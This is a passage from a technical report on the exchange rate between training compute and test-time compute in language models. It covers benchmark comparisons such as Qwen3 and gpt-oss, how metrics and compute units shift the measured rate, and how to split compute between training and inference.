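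At small budgets, RL replaced some of the thinking. The version trained with a 4,000-token limit scored 36% at the second-smallest budget, while the original model scored only 8% at the third and didn't pass 36% until the fourth. Beyond their training limit, the RL-trained versions soon stopped improving, and the original model overtook them. Scoring above 54% required using the model with less RL and letting it think for longer.

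## Do stronger models gain more or less from extra test-time compute?

In the Hex equation, a tenfold larger search adds 250 Elo to every program, no matter how much it was trained. Language models may not work this way. A better-trained model might gain more from each tenfold increase in thinking, because it has more useful knowledge to reason with. It might also gain less, because it can already answer the questions that extra thinking would have helped with. Economists call two inputs complements if more of one raises the value of the other, and substitutes if more of one lowers it.

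### What each view does to the curve

Both views fit into one equation, which adds a term to the log-linear form:

score = a log T + b log I + c (log T × log I).

For a given model, ten times more test-time compute adds b + c log T points. If c is zero, every model gains the same amount. If c is positive, training and thinking are complements, and if it is negative, they are substitutes. The exchange rate is then

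r = (a + c log I) / (b + c log T).

A developer can cut training compute (T) and add test-time compute (I) to keep performance the same. If the two are complements, the exchange rate rises as this trade continues, so each further cut in training requires more test-time compute than the last, and the iso-performance curve bends towards the vertical. If they are substitutes, the rate falls, so the curve bows outwards and test-time compute can replace a great deal of training.

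Suppose a and b are both 10 points, and both logarithms are zero for some starting model. Making up for a hundredfold cut in its training compute then takes about 2,200 times as much test-time compute if the two are complements (c = 2), 100 times as much if c is zero, and 27 times as much if they are substitutes (c = −2).

### Models too weak to benefit

Noam Brown thinks training compute and test-time compute are complements. In an interview with Latent Space, Brown said that a pretrained model needs a certain level of capability before it benefits much from extra thinking, and that reasoning methods would have achieved almost nothing on OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2. Brown compared this to a pigeon, which would not get better at chess if it thought for a thousand years. The hosts add that OpenAI probably could not have gone straight from GPT-3 to o1, though they admit that nobody has tested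 this. In the 2026 talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown extends the argument to current models, whose performance depends more on test-time compute as they become more capable.

Alibaba's Qwen3 models can be used to test the threshold because they can answer with or without a long chain of thought. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives scores in both modes for models with 0.6 to 235 billion parameters.

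| Parameters | AIME 2024, without and with thinking | Gain (points) | MATH-500, without and with thinking | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 3.4%, 10.7% | 7.3 | 55.2%, 77.6% | 22.4 |
| 1.7 billion | 13.4%, 48.3% | 34.9 | 73.0%, 93.4% | 20.4 |
| 4 billion | 25.0%, 73.8% | 48.8 | 84.8%, 97.0% | 12.2 |
| 8 billion | 29.1%, 76.0% | 46.9 | 87.4%, 97.4% | 10.0 |
| 14 billion | 31.7%, 79.3% | 47.6 | 90.0%, 96.8% | 6.8 |
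| 32 billion | 31.0%, 81.4% | 50.4 | 88.6%, 97.2% | 8.6 |
| 235 billion (22 billion active) | 40.1%, 85.7% | 45.6 | 91.2%, 98.0% | 6.8 |

On AIME, thinking adds 7 points for the smallest model and nearly 50 for those with 4 billion parameters or more. On the easier MATH-500 problems, the gain shrinks as the models grow. So for the same models, size and thinking look like complements on AIME but substitutes on MATH-500.

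Comparing models at equal performance gives a clearer result. On AIME 2024, the 1.7-billion-parameter model with thinking beats the largest model without it, although the largest uses about 13 times as many parameters on every token. The 0.6-billion-parameter model with thinking scores slightly below the 1.7-billion one without it on AIME 2024 (10.7% against 13.4%), but above it on AIME 2025 (15.1% against 9.8%). Thinking therefore makes up for a roughly threefold difference in parameters used per token for the smallest model, and at least a thirteenfold difference for the next smallest. Results on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, are similar. This pattern fits the steep part of an L-shaped curve and supports Brown's claim.

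The threshold depends on more than size, since GPT-2's largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, almost as many as the Qwen3 model that gained 35 points. Qwen3's training was far more extensive, and the models with up to 14 billion parameters also learned to reason by imitating larger ones. A model that had to discover reasoning through its own RL might need to be bigger. These results also don't give an exchange rate, because the scores are reported without the number of tokens used in each mode.

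An informal poker experiment also suggests that stronger models gain more. In *Game-theoretic reasoning scales in general and with test-time compute*, the blogger weyxie gave three Claude models simplified end-of-hand situations. All three played badly without reasoning. With reasoning, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 played well, but the smaller Haiku 4.5 still played badly. The post gives no scores, so the size of the difference is unclear.

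Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025) report a much higher threshold in *Kinetics*, with a different cause. They varied the size of Qwen3 models and the maximum length of their reasoning to find the most accurate combination at each budget. When only arithmetic counts toward the budget, every model size is the best choice at some budget level. When reading from memory also counts, it is better to use a larger model before lengthening the reasoning, up to about 14 billion parameters. This is because a model stores data about every earlier token, and this data shrinks much less than the model does from larger models to smaller ones. For 32,000 tokens, the 0.6-billion-parameter model needs 3.5 gigabytes, nearly three times its size, while the 32-billion-parameter model needs only 8 gigabytes. Longer reasoning can therefore still help small models, but it uses the hardware poorly.

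For some questions, extra thinking helps little, however strong the model is. Brown's example is a person's date of birth. If a model without web access hasn't learned the date, thinking longer can at best produce an educated guess.

### The two gpt-oss models

OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on the same day in August 2025, and used about nine times as much compute to train the larger one. Ruiloba Portilla plotted each model's scores against the number of tokens it used at low, medium and high effort, and compared the slopes. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model's score rose 5.15 times as much per additional token. On tau2-bench, which tests agents on customer service tasks, the smaller model's score rose more per additional token.

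Ruiloba Portilla suggests that benchmark difficulty explains the difference. The larger model tended to have the steeper slope on benchmarks that rank as hard on Epoch AI's difficulty index, and the smaller model on easier ones, though the match is not exact. Long tasks may also favour the larger model.

The factor of 5.15 is a ratio of slopes per token, not of gains per tenfold increase in compute, so it depends on how many tokens each model generates. If both models gained the same number of points but the larger one used a fifth as many extra tokens, its slope would be five times as steep. Each slope also comes from only three effort settings. The larger model uses 1.4 times as many active parameters per token, so its advantage per FLOP is a factor of about 3.6.

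### Two models, an easy problem and a hard one

Differences in problem difficulty can explain both patterns, even if the exchange rate never changes. Suppose a weaker model solves an easy problem in 20% of attempts and a hard one in 0.1%, while a stronger model solves them in 70% and 2%. The table shows the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, assuming a perfect verifier.

| Attempts | Easy, weaker model | Easy, stronger model | Hard, weaker model | Hard, stronger model |
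|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 70% | 0.1% | 2% |
| 10 | 89% | Almost 100% | 1.0% | 18% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 9.5% | 87% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 63% | Almost 100% |

On the easy problem, going from one attempt to ten adds 69 points for the weaker model and 30 for the stronger. On the hard problem, it adds less than one point for the weaker model and 16 for the stronger. The stronger model also gains more on the hard problem from 10 attempts to 100 (68 points against 8.5), but the weaker model gains more from 100 to 1,000 (54 points against 13).

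The gain depends on how often the model currently fails. If it fails with probability q, ten times as many attempts reduce this to q¹⁰, so the gain is q − q¹⁰. The gain is largest, about 70 percentage points, when q is about 0.77, which means the model now succeeds 23% of the time. Models that almost always succeed or almost always fail gain little.

Yet at every target, the weaker model needs about 20 times as many attempts as the stronger one on the hard problem and 5.4 times as many on the easy problem. If the stronger model had ten times the training compute and both used the same compute per attempt, the exchange rate would be 1.3 on the hard problem and 0.73 on the easy one. A large difference in gains is therefore not enough to show that an iso-performance curve bends.

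*Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of repeated sampling, plotted the share of a test's problems solved against the logarithm of the number of samples. Models from the same family traced S-shaped curves with the same slope but different horizontal positions. A stronger model is further up the curve with the same number of samples, so it gains more than a weaker one from extra samples if both are near the bottom, and less if both are near the top.

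### Points or odds

The verdict also depends on whether the comparison uses accuracy or log-odds. The odds of success are p/(1 − p), so 50% means odds of 1 and 90% means odds of 9. With u = 1/(1 − p), making k attempts instead of one multiplies the odds by

1 + u + u² + … + u^(k−1).

A higher success rate gives a larger u, so the stronger model always gains more log-odds from repeated sampling on a single problem. On the easy problem above, ten attempts multiply the weaker model's odds of success by 33 and the stronger model's by about 73,000, although the weaker model's success rate rises by more than twice as many percentage points.

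Reversals are less extreme in real models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports scores at each effort level and describes the returns to longer reasoning as log-linear on most tasks. The table compares scores at low and high effort. For the three tests that OpenAI ran both with and without tools, it uses the scores without tools.

| Test | 120b gain (points) | 20b gain (points) | 120b odds multiplied by | 20b odds multiplied by |
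|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.7 | 6.7 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Aider Polyglot (coding) | 20.4 | 17.6 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 14.5 | 23.3 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 39.5 | 50.0 | 17.7 | 16.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 13.0 | 14.7 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| MMLU | 4.1 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

On AIME 2024, GPQA Diamond and MMLU, the smaller model gains more in points and the larger model gains slightly more in odds. On Aider Polyglot, the larger model gains more in points and the smaller model gains more in odds. These differences in odds are small enough to be noise, and on the 2025 AIME problems the smaller model gains more on both measures. The larger model has its clearest advantage on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of expert questions where both models score below 15%. That fits the difficulty explanation, but SWE-bench Verified does not fit it well, because the larger model gains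 much less than the smaller one there even though it only goes from 48% to 62%, far from the ceiling.

Competitive programming ratings avoid the ceiling because Elo is a log-odds scale. On Codeforces problems without tools, high effort added 868 Elo for the larger model and 864 for the smaller, which is nearly the neutral case, where every model gains the same. With a tool for running code, however, the smaller model gained 1,265 and the larger one 969.

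The Qwen3 scores fit the difficulty explanation better. Models that started between 25% and 32% gained the most, 47 to 50 points. The model that started at 55% gained 22 points, and the one that started at 91% gained 7. The sampling formula also predicts the largest gains for starting scores close to the 25% to 32% range, though it assumes independent attempts, and a long chain of thought is not a set of independent attempts.

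But thinking improves the smallest Qwen3 model's odds of a correct answer unusually little on both tests. On MATH-500, the model gains the most points, yet its odds are multiplied by only 2.8, compared with 5.2 to 5.8 for the models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and 3.4 to 4.7 for the three largest. Its odds also increase the least on AIME. A shared S-curve would not produce these small increases, so they are better evidence for a threshold than the 7-point gain on AIME.

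*GIM* (2026), a benchmark whose problems each combine several kinds of reasoning, measures ability directly in log-odds units. Going from low to high effort added 0.92 units for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.65 for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6. Among OpenAI's models, the smaller one gained more, with 0.74 for GPT-5.4 Mini and 0.62 for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 Pro, a stronger version, gained only 0.01 from its last step, from high to extra-high. The extra thinking had stopped helping even though there was still room to improve, since the strongest models earned full marks on at most 39% of the problems.

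### Newer models with very large budgets

Short tests at a few effort settings may miss most of what a strong model can do with more compute. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from three generations of Claude Opus and GPT, with between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt. The models could submit up to 999 answers, and half the runs included feedback on whether each answer was correct. On every test except HealthBench, which covers medical conversations, newer models improved faster once they began to succeed. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving up to larger budgets. However, the study used only 12 FrontierMath problems, so each one counts for about 8 percentage points.

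Newer generations of models improved mostly by solving more tasks and solving them more consistently. Gains in token efficiency were less regular. On three of the benchmarks, covering mathematics, command-line work and hacking exercises, both kinds of gain were largest on hard tasks. Training compute and test-time compute again look like complements, but newer models also have more RL and better training for long tasks, so the result can't be credited to training compute alone.

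One hacking test in the same study, a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network, shows both ends of the S-curve. McFadyen and colleagues had data for five models with budgets of up to 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, stopped improving because it could get no further into the attack, while Mythos Preview, the newest, stopped improving once it was completing most of the steps. The three models released between them were still improving at the largest budgets they were given.

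The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that no model finished this attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI concludes that a fixed token budget hides the most capability on long tasks, because models run out of tokens on those first. A test with a small budget would make Mythos Preview look closer to the older models than it is. In a separate comparison on private hacking tasks, AISI and the company Irregular also found that newer models kept improving at budgets where older ones gained little.

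A model can appear not to benefit from more thinking because it fills its context window, the amount of text it can handle at once. In *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that work with company data, the GPT-6 and Claude models improved at every effort setting, gaining between 1.9 and 11.5 points from high to extra-high. Qwen 3.8 Max fell from 26.3 at medium effort to 24.4 at high, but it has a shorter context window and accounted for all 65 runs that filled the window. Gemini 3.8 Flash also fell slightly after medium effort, from 26.9 to 26.2, without filling its window.

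More thinking can also hurt strong models. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested models on questions padded with irrelevant details. All the Claude models became less accurate as they reasoned for longer, particularly with several distractions, while OpenAI's o-series stayed almost perfect. Two open models with 32 billion parameters improved, but the much larger DeepSeek-R1 gave erratic results. The paper suggests that large models may be more prone to distraction. But it tested few models, and they came from very different families, so the training method seems just as likely a cause as size.

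### Training for one attempt or for many

A developer can change how much a model gains from repeated sampling without changing its training compute. Ordinary training rewards a model for getting each answer right on the first attempt. Raising the model's success rate on a problem from 50% to 90% greatly helps a user who samples once, but makes almost no difference to one who samples 100 times.

Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, adjust the training to match the number of attempts N that the user will make. In fine-tuning on worked examples, they multiply the usual update for each example by

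N p (1 − p)^(N−1) / (1 − (1 − p)^N),

where p is the model's current chance of producing the correct answer. For N = 64, the weight is 0.72 when p is 1% and 0.008 when p is 10%. The model thus learns mainly from problems it would probably still fail after 64 attempts. The weights need no extra samples, so the training takes about the same compute.

The experiment used the MATH problems and Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model scored 15.8% with one attempt and 59.8% with 64. After training for 64 attempts, it scored 13.5% and 67.6%, so the gain from sampling rose from 44 points to 54. A version trained for 16 attempts reached 59.8% with 32 attempts, half as many as the ordinary model needed. The standard errors are about two points, so the saving could be somewhat more or less than half. Ordinary fine-tuning is still the better choice for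 a user who makes only one attempt.

RL usually moves a model in the other direction. Cheng and colleagues' experiments showed that it can lower the chance of success over many attempts, and the *Qwen3 Technical Report* has a milder case. RL on an 8-billion-parameter model raised its AIME 2024 accuracy with one attempt from 55.0% to 67.6%, but left the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts at 90.0%, so the gain from sampling fell from 35 points to 22. For anyone with a reliable way to check answers and enough compute for 64 attempts, the 17,920 GPU-hours of RL made no difference on this test. Training the same starting model to imitate a larger one took 1,800 GPU-hours and raised accuracy to 74.4% with one attempt and 93.3% with 64, although the second increase is only one more problem out of 30.

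## How does the choice of measure change the rate?

Measuring gains in percentage points rather than odds can change whether stronger models appear to gain more from extra thinking. The exchange rate is the same under either measure, because it depends on which combinations of training and test-time compute perform equally well. But it does depend on how a test averages over its problems and on the unit used for test-time compute, such as tokens or FLOP.

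### Relabelling a score

Suppose a score S depends on training compute T and test-time compute I, and g is any increasing function, such as the one that turns accuracy into log-odds. Two combinations with equal scores also have equal values of g(S), and unequal scores stay unequal. The iso-performance curves are therefore the same curves with different labels. At any point, the exchange rate is the ratio of two slopes,

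r = (∂S/∂ log T) / (∂S/∂ log I).

Replacing S with g(S) multiplies both slopes by g′(S), which cancels.

In Hex, a program rated −500 should score 5.3% against a perfect opponent. A tenfold larger search adds 250 Elo and raises the score to 19.2%, a gain of 14 points. For a program rated −1,000, the same 250 Elo raises the score from 0.3% to 1.3%, a gain of one point. Yet both programs need about 16 times as much search to make up for a tenfold cut in training.

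Dividing two gains can still give the wrong rate. For the program rated −500, ten times more training compute adds 300 Elo and raises the expected score to 24.0%, a gain of 18.7 points. Dividing that by the 13.9 points from search gives 1.35 instead of 1.2, because expected score is not linear in Elo and the two steps end at different scores. Matching performance directly works on any scale, but dividing gains works only on a scale where each gain is constant.

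*Two AI Metrics Diverged* points out that researchers often choose a metric because it ranks models correctly, whether or not the gaps between scores are meaningful. That is a problem when measuring how far ahead the best models are, but calculating an exchange rate requires only the ranking.

### Averaging over problems

The ranking can change when a score is an average over many problems. Suppose a test is half calculations and half questions of fact. For calculations, ten times more training compute doubles the odds of success and ten times more thinking quadruples them, so the exchange rate is 0.5. For questions of fact, these effects are reversed, so the rate is 2. A developer then cuts training compute tenfold and adds thinking until the average score returns to its original level. The table shows how much more thinking that takes, with the exchange rate in brackets. Loss here is the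 average of −log p, where p is the chance of success on each problem.

| Accuracy before the cut (calculations, facts) | Matching average accuracy | Matching average log-odds | Matching average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 5% | 3.9 times (0.59) | 10 times (1.0) | 23 times (1.36) |
| 95%, 50% | 58 times (1.76) | 10 times (1.0) | 75 times (1.88) |

Each average weights the problems differently. Average accuracy responds most to problems that the model solves about half the time, so it mainly reflects the calculations in the first row and the facts in the second. Average loss responds most to problems that the model usually fails. If both groups had the same exchange rate, every average would give that rate, so the choice of average matters only when a test mixes problems that respond differently to training and thinking, as most large benchmarks probably do.

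Switching from pass@1 to pass@k has a similar effect. On a single problem, pass@k always rises with pass@1, so the switch changes the scores but not the ranking of models. On a whole test, it can reverse the ranking. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% with any number of attempts. A model that solves every problem 30% of the time scores 30% with one attempt and 97% with ten.

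Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, measured how this choice affects the return to training. They tested checkpoints of the Pythia language models on 128 GSM8K problems and fitted

−log(pass@k) = E₀ + C₀ / C^α,

where C is pretraining compute and the other three constants depend on k. As k rose from 1 to 10,000, the exponent α rose from 0.12 to 0.375. Ten times more training compute therefore removes 24% of the reducible part of the error at one attempt, but 58% at 10,000 attempts. The irreducible part E₀ fell from about 2 to zero. A value of 2 would cap pass@1 at about 14% however much training the model had, while pass@10,000 has no such cap. Two researchers who measured the value of longer reasoning in these models, one by pass@1 and the other by pass@10,000, could easily report different exchange rates.

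The measured return to sampling also depends on which problems a benchmark includes. For one problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, k. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed this for individual MATH problems, but found that −log(pass@k) for the whole set fell only as a power of k. They proved that it falls as k^(−b) when the density of problems with a single-attempt success rate of p is proportional to p^(b−1) near p = 0. If success rates are spread evenly, b is 1 and ten times as many attempts cut failures tenfold. If very hard problems are common enough to make b equal 0.5, the same increase cuts failures only 3.2-fold.

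A model's pass@k on a test can't be worked out from its average accuracy alone. If a model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 2% of the time, its average accuracy is 26%, and putting that into the formula for ten attempts gives 95%. The correct pass@10 is 59%, because all ten attempts usually fail on the harder problem. Roberts and colleagues avoid this error by fitting a distribution of success rates. They also fitted the same checkpoints with a loss based on −log(pass@k). Both fits favoured smaller models trained for longer than the usual rule of thumb recommends, but the accuracy fit favoured them more strongly.

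### Floors and ceilings

Researchers often can't measure a rate at the ends of a test's range, even when it is steady in the middle. Ord notes in an essay for Forethought that, on charts with a logarithmic horizontal axis, the curves for o1 and for plain repeated sampling look straight for scores of about 20% to 80%. Over a wider range, they must become S-shaped because no score can exceed 100%.

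If ten times as much compute triples the odds of success, raising a score from 50% to 51% takes 9% more compute, while raising it from 98% to 99% takes 4.4 times the compute. A one-point error in a score therefore hardly affects the estimated exchange rate when the score is near 50%, but it can change the estimate by more than a factor of three when the score is near 100%.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* derives an S-curve for accuracy from the way loss falls with training. If an answer has m tokens and the model gets each one right with probability e^(−L), where L is the reducible loss, its accuracy is e^(−mL). When L falls as a power of training compute, accuracy plotted against the logarithm of compute follows an S-curve that is steepest at 37% accuracy, not 50%. When accuracy is near 100%, the error rate is about mL, so halving the error rate requires halving L. Under DeepMind's Chinchilla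 scaling law, halving L takes about 90 times as much training compute.

Tests that require a long chain of correct steps have a similar problem at low scores. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) describes how scoring only the final answer keeps results near zero until each step is very reliable. If a problem takes 20 steps, a model that gets each step right 60% of the time solves it less than once in 10,000 attempts, and one that gets each step right 80% of the time solves it about 1% of the time. Both would probably score close to zero on a test of 100 problems, although the second is much better. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time would score about 36%.

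These limits come from the test, and they hide the exchange rate without changing it. A limit in the model itself does change the rate. If a weaker model stops improving at 40% no matter how much test-time compute it uses, it can't match a stronger model's 60%, even though the test can measure higher scores. In Hex, perfect play is a limit of the test, while the flat upper part of each network's search curve is a limit of the model.

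According to Ord, a better model's curve can lie further left than an older one's, rise more steeply, or level off higher. A shift to the left means the better model reaches the same score with a constant factor less compute, which Ord considers the least impressive of the three. The exchange rate comes from the horizontal distance between the curves of two models with different amounts of training. That distance is the same at every score if one curve is a shifted copy of the other, but it varies with the score if the slopes differ. Above the weaker model's plateau, there is no distance to measure.

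The two curves must also reach some of the same scores. On Ord's chart of the ARC-AGI puzzles, the o1 models score between 8% and 32% and the o3 models between 76% and 88%, so they can't be compared at the same score. The o3 models also received extra training on these puzzles.

Some plateaus come from the test's settings. McFadyen and colleagues warn that limits on time or the number of turns can look like a limit on what more compute can achieve. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs across Benchmarks, Reasoning Modes* (2026) reports that raising the maximum output length recovered lost performance and could change which model ranked higher.

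### Using compute to measure performance

Some scores have no natural scale. In the video game StarPilot, a program needs some skill at aiming and dodging to score 5 or 10 points, but not much more to reach 15 or 20. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) replaces such scores with intrinsic performance, the least training compute with which a model of any size in a given family reaches the same score. In several games and a digit-recognition task, intrinsic performance grew as a power of model size when practice was plentiful, and as a power of the amount of practice when the model was large enough.

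The same idea gives the exchange rate directly if we rate each system by the training compute that would match its performance at a fixed reference amount of test-time compute. By definition, ten times more training compute raises the rating by one order of magnitude. Starting from the reference, ten times more test-time compute raises it by 1/r orders of magnitude, or 0.83 in Hex. The compute-equivalent gains of Davidson and colleagues use the same principle.

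*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) applies a version of this measure to language models. It fits a curve to a baseline model's loss during training, then finds the training step at which the baseline reached a variant's loss. This requires only one baseline run, but mid-run snapshots can be weaker than models fully trained with the same compute. Hilton and colleagues also used snapshots, and give this weakness as one reason not to rely on their exact exponents.

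Intrinsic performance is undefined for a system that outscores every model in the family, which is quite likely for a strong model with a large thinking budget. Extrapolating beyond the family requires a measure that changes smoothly with compute. Hilton and colleagues found one for CoinRun, where the player either gets a coin or doesn't. The ratio of failures to successes fell as a power of intrinsic performance. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, used a variant of Elo for single-player games and predicted the results of training runs with up to 100 times more compute. Neither approach solves the averaging problem, since a researcher must still decide what counts as the same score.

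### From tokens to FLOP

The slope of an iso-performance curve is more sensitive to the choice of units on the two compute axes than to the choice of score. Switching from one unit of compute to another changes the slope whenever the conversion between them depends on the model's size or the length of its answer.

Ruiloba Portilla estimates that on GPQA Diamond, models with a tenth of the training compute used 14.4 times as many tokens to reach the same score, which gives a rate of 1.16. But the weaker models are probably smaller, so they use fewer FLOP per token. If they have 3.2 times fewer parameters, as when developers scale parameters and data equally, they use only about 4.5 times as many FLOP (14.4/3.2), and the rate is 0.66.

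This correction depends on how the developers used the extra training compute:

| Use of ten times more training compute | Difference in active parameters | FLOP ratio at equal score | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on more data | None | 14.4 | 1.16 |
| In the same pattern as the two gpt-oss models | 1.4 times | 10 | 1.0 |
| Equally on parameters and data | 3.2 times | 4.5 | 0.66 |
| All on more parameters | 10 times | 1.4 | 0.16 |

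The table includes a gpt-oss row because many current models are mixtures of experts, and dividing by 3.2 can overcorrect for such models. Without the parameter counts, the published token counts are consistent with any rate from about 0.2 to 1.2.

Hilton and colleagues ran into the same problem with small game-playing networks. When they measured size in parameters, the best size for a given amount of training compute seemed quite different for deep and wide networks. The difference mostly disappeared when they measured size in FLOP per evaluation.

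### Memory, delay, energy and price

FLOP counts also leave out the time a chip spends fetching data. For each token, the chip has to read the model's parameters and the stored data about earlier tokens, called the cache. A busy server reads the parameters once for a whole batch of requests, but each request has its own cache. Since the cache grows with every token, total cache reading grows as the square of the answer's length.

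Sadhukhan and colleagues therefore add memory traffic to FLOP, converting the traffic into the number of operations the chip could have done in the same time. By FLOP alone, generating 8,000 tokens with a 14-billion-parameter model uses about as much compute as generating 24,000 with a 4-billion-parameter one. When cache reading dominates, it uses as much as generating only 9,000 with the smaller model, because doubling the size of a Qwen3 model enlarges its cache by just 18%.

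Suppose the smaller model needed 24,000 tokens to match the larger one's 8,000, and the larger one had twelve times the training compute. The exchange rate would be about zero if measured in FLOP. It would be 0.8 if measured only by cache reading, because the smaller model's answer would require about seven times as much. The same calculation for the GPQA pair gives about 2.2, but this is an upper limit because cache reading is a small part of the work for answers of a few hundred tokens.

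This result depends on the software and the hardware. Sparse attention, which reads only the most relevant parts of the cache, made small models competitive again over a wider range of budgets. Sadhukhan and colleagues also assume large batches. On a personal computer that handles one request at a time, reading the parameters can take the most time, which favours small models.

Ranking methods by delay instead of token use can reverse their order. A chip generating text spends much of its time waiting for data, so it can work on several attempts at once with little extra delay, but it has to write a single long chain one token at a time. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports a comparison in which sequential reasoning used tokens more efficiently but took 1.6 times as long as parallel attempts to reach comparable accuracy. The sequential method would therefore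 suit a company paying for each token better than a user waiting for an answer.

Adding GPUs reduces delay less than proportionally. Zhao, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Scaling the Right Thing?*, ran reasoning models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on one or more GPUs. For one 14-billion-parameter model, four GPUs cut the delay by a factor of 1.7, so each answer used about 2.4 times as much GPU time. The 1.5-billion-parameter models were slower on several GPUs than on one. Accuracy levelled off as delay increased, whereas earlier studies had found a linear relationship between accuracy and the number of tokens.

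Measuring energy changes the ranking again. *Beyond Test-Time Compute Strategies* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, 2025) compared Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on MMLU. Chain of thought multiplied the smaller model's energy use by 120 to 150. The larger model answered directly, scored higher, and used only 35% to 65% more energy than the smaller one did without reasoning. Going by FLOP, the larger model should have used about eight times as much energy as the smaller one, and reasoning should have increased energy use far less than it did. A chain of at most 512 tokens multiplies the arithmetic by 140 only if the question is about four tokens long. The experiment handled one request at a time, which leaves much of the chip's capacity unused while the model generates text, so reasoning would probably increase energy use by less on a busy server.

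The best choice also varies by task. According to *The Energy Cost of Reasoning* (2025), for similar energy, reasoning improved a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy in mathematics 7.5 times as much as switching to a larger model did. In coding, the larger model was the better use of energy at low accuracy, but reasoning was better at high accuracy.

Price includes all of these costs plus the provider's profit margin, and it changes quickly. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a set of benchmarks falls by a factor of about 73 a year. At that pace, a six-month difference in release dates could by itself make the older of two models 8.5 times as expensive as the newer one at equal performance. If their training compute differed by one order of magnitude, that would shift an exchange rate measured in dollars by 0.93.

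### What researchers need to report

McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing performance as a curve over a range of test-time compute, with the same range for every model. To calculate an exchange rate, researchers also need curves that reach some of the same scores, and they should state the scores at which they matched the models. Publishing success rates for each problem, rather than only a single average, would let others recalculate the result with a different average or number of attempts.

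Readers also need to know what the compute figures include. When McFadyen and colleagues compared published tests, some set limits in tokens and others in turns or hours, so they had to estimate token equivalents from their own runs. Their totals include input, output and reasoning tokens but exclude the grading model's tokens. To convert such totals to FLOP and memory traffic, readers also need the number of active parameters and the typical length of the text. The count should include failed attempts and verifier calls. If the unit is time, energy or money, the hardware, batch size and date matter as well.

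Researchers should report pretraining and RL compute separately, along with each model's size and amount of training data. They should also describe what feedback the models received and how many answers they could submit. A model that is told whether each answer is correct has a perfect verifier, so its exchange rate isn't comparable with that of a model that has to check its own answers.

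## How should a developer divide compute between training and use?

A developer who knows the exchange rate can work out the cheapest way to reach a given level of performance. Suppose the model will work on n problems. Training takes T and each problem takes I, so the total is

C = T + nI.

If b orders of magnitude of training compute can replace a orders of magnitude of test-time compute, the exchange rate r is a/b. Where the iso-performance curve is straight, I = K·T^(−r), and the constant K depends only on the level of performance. Raising training compute by 1% then adds 1% of T to the total and removes about r% of nI. More training is worthwhile until the two amounts are equal, which happens when

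T = r·nI.

Training's share of the total is then r/(1 + r), or a/(a + b). Epoch AI, which derived this result, gives an example with 300 units of compute, a = 2 and b = 1. If a developer splits the budget equally, with 150 units for each, raising training compute by 0.1 orders of magnitude and cutting test-time compute by 0.2 leaves performance unchanged but lowers the total to about 283 units. If the developer instead starts with 200 units for training and 100 for use, as the formula recommends, the same step raises the total to 315, and the reverse step raises it to 317.

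Training's share of compute is 54% at the Hex rate of 1.18 and 59% at the survey's rate of 1.45 for repeated sampling with expensive checking.

| Exchange rate | Best share for training | Growth in both training and total test-time compute when the number of problems rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 4.6 times |
| 1 | 50% | 3.2 times |
| 1.18 | 54% | 2.9 times |
| 1.45 | 59% | 2.6 times |
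| 2 | 67% | 2.2 times |

The best split between training and test-time compute doesn't depend on the number of problems, because the developer trains a different model when that number changes. At the Hex rate, a developer with ten times as many problems should use 2.9 times as much training compute. The better model needs 3.5 times less compute per problem, so total test-time compute also rises 2.9 times and the split stays the same. In the first section's invented example, where the rate is 1.2, the model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP is the best choice for about 8 billion problems, and the one trained with 10²³ FLOP is best for about 50 million.

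An error in the rate wastes little compute. If the true rate is 1.18, an equal split uses 0.3% more compute than the best split. A developer who puts 90% into training uses about 50% more than necessary, and one who puts 10% into training uses about 80% more. The best amounts for training and use differ by more than a factor of ten only if the rate is below 0.1 or above 10.

The same method works when pretraining and RL have separate exchange rates with test-time compute. The best budget gives each an amount equal to its own rate times the total test-time compute. With a rate of 1.18 for pretraining and 0.5 for RL, the split is 44% for pretraining, 19% for RL and 37% for test-time compute. These percentages are only an illustration, because the two rates come from very different systems. Still, they suggest that the RL budgets of the first reasoning models, at a few percent of pretraining,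 were small for widely used models.

### When the rule fails

The curve only needs to be straight near the split the developer chooses, because r is the local slope. In its analysis of increasing returns, Epoch AI notes that a developer can keep scaling up both kinds of compute even if the trade-off holds only over a limited range of ratios between them. If the curve bends, there is still a best split, but the share changes along the curve.

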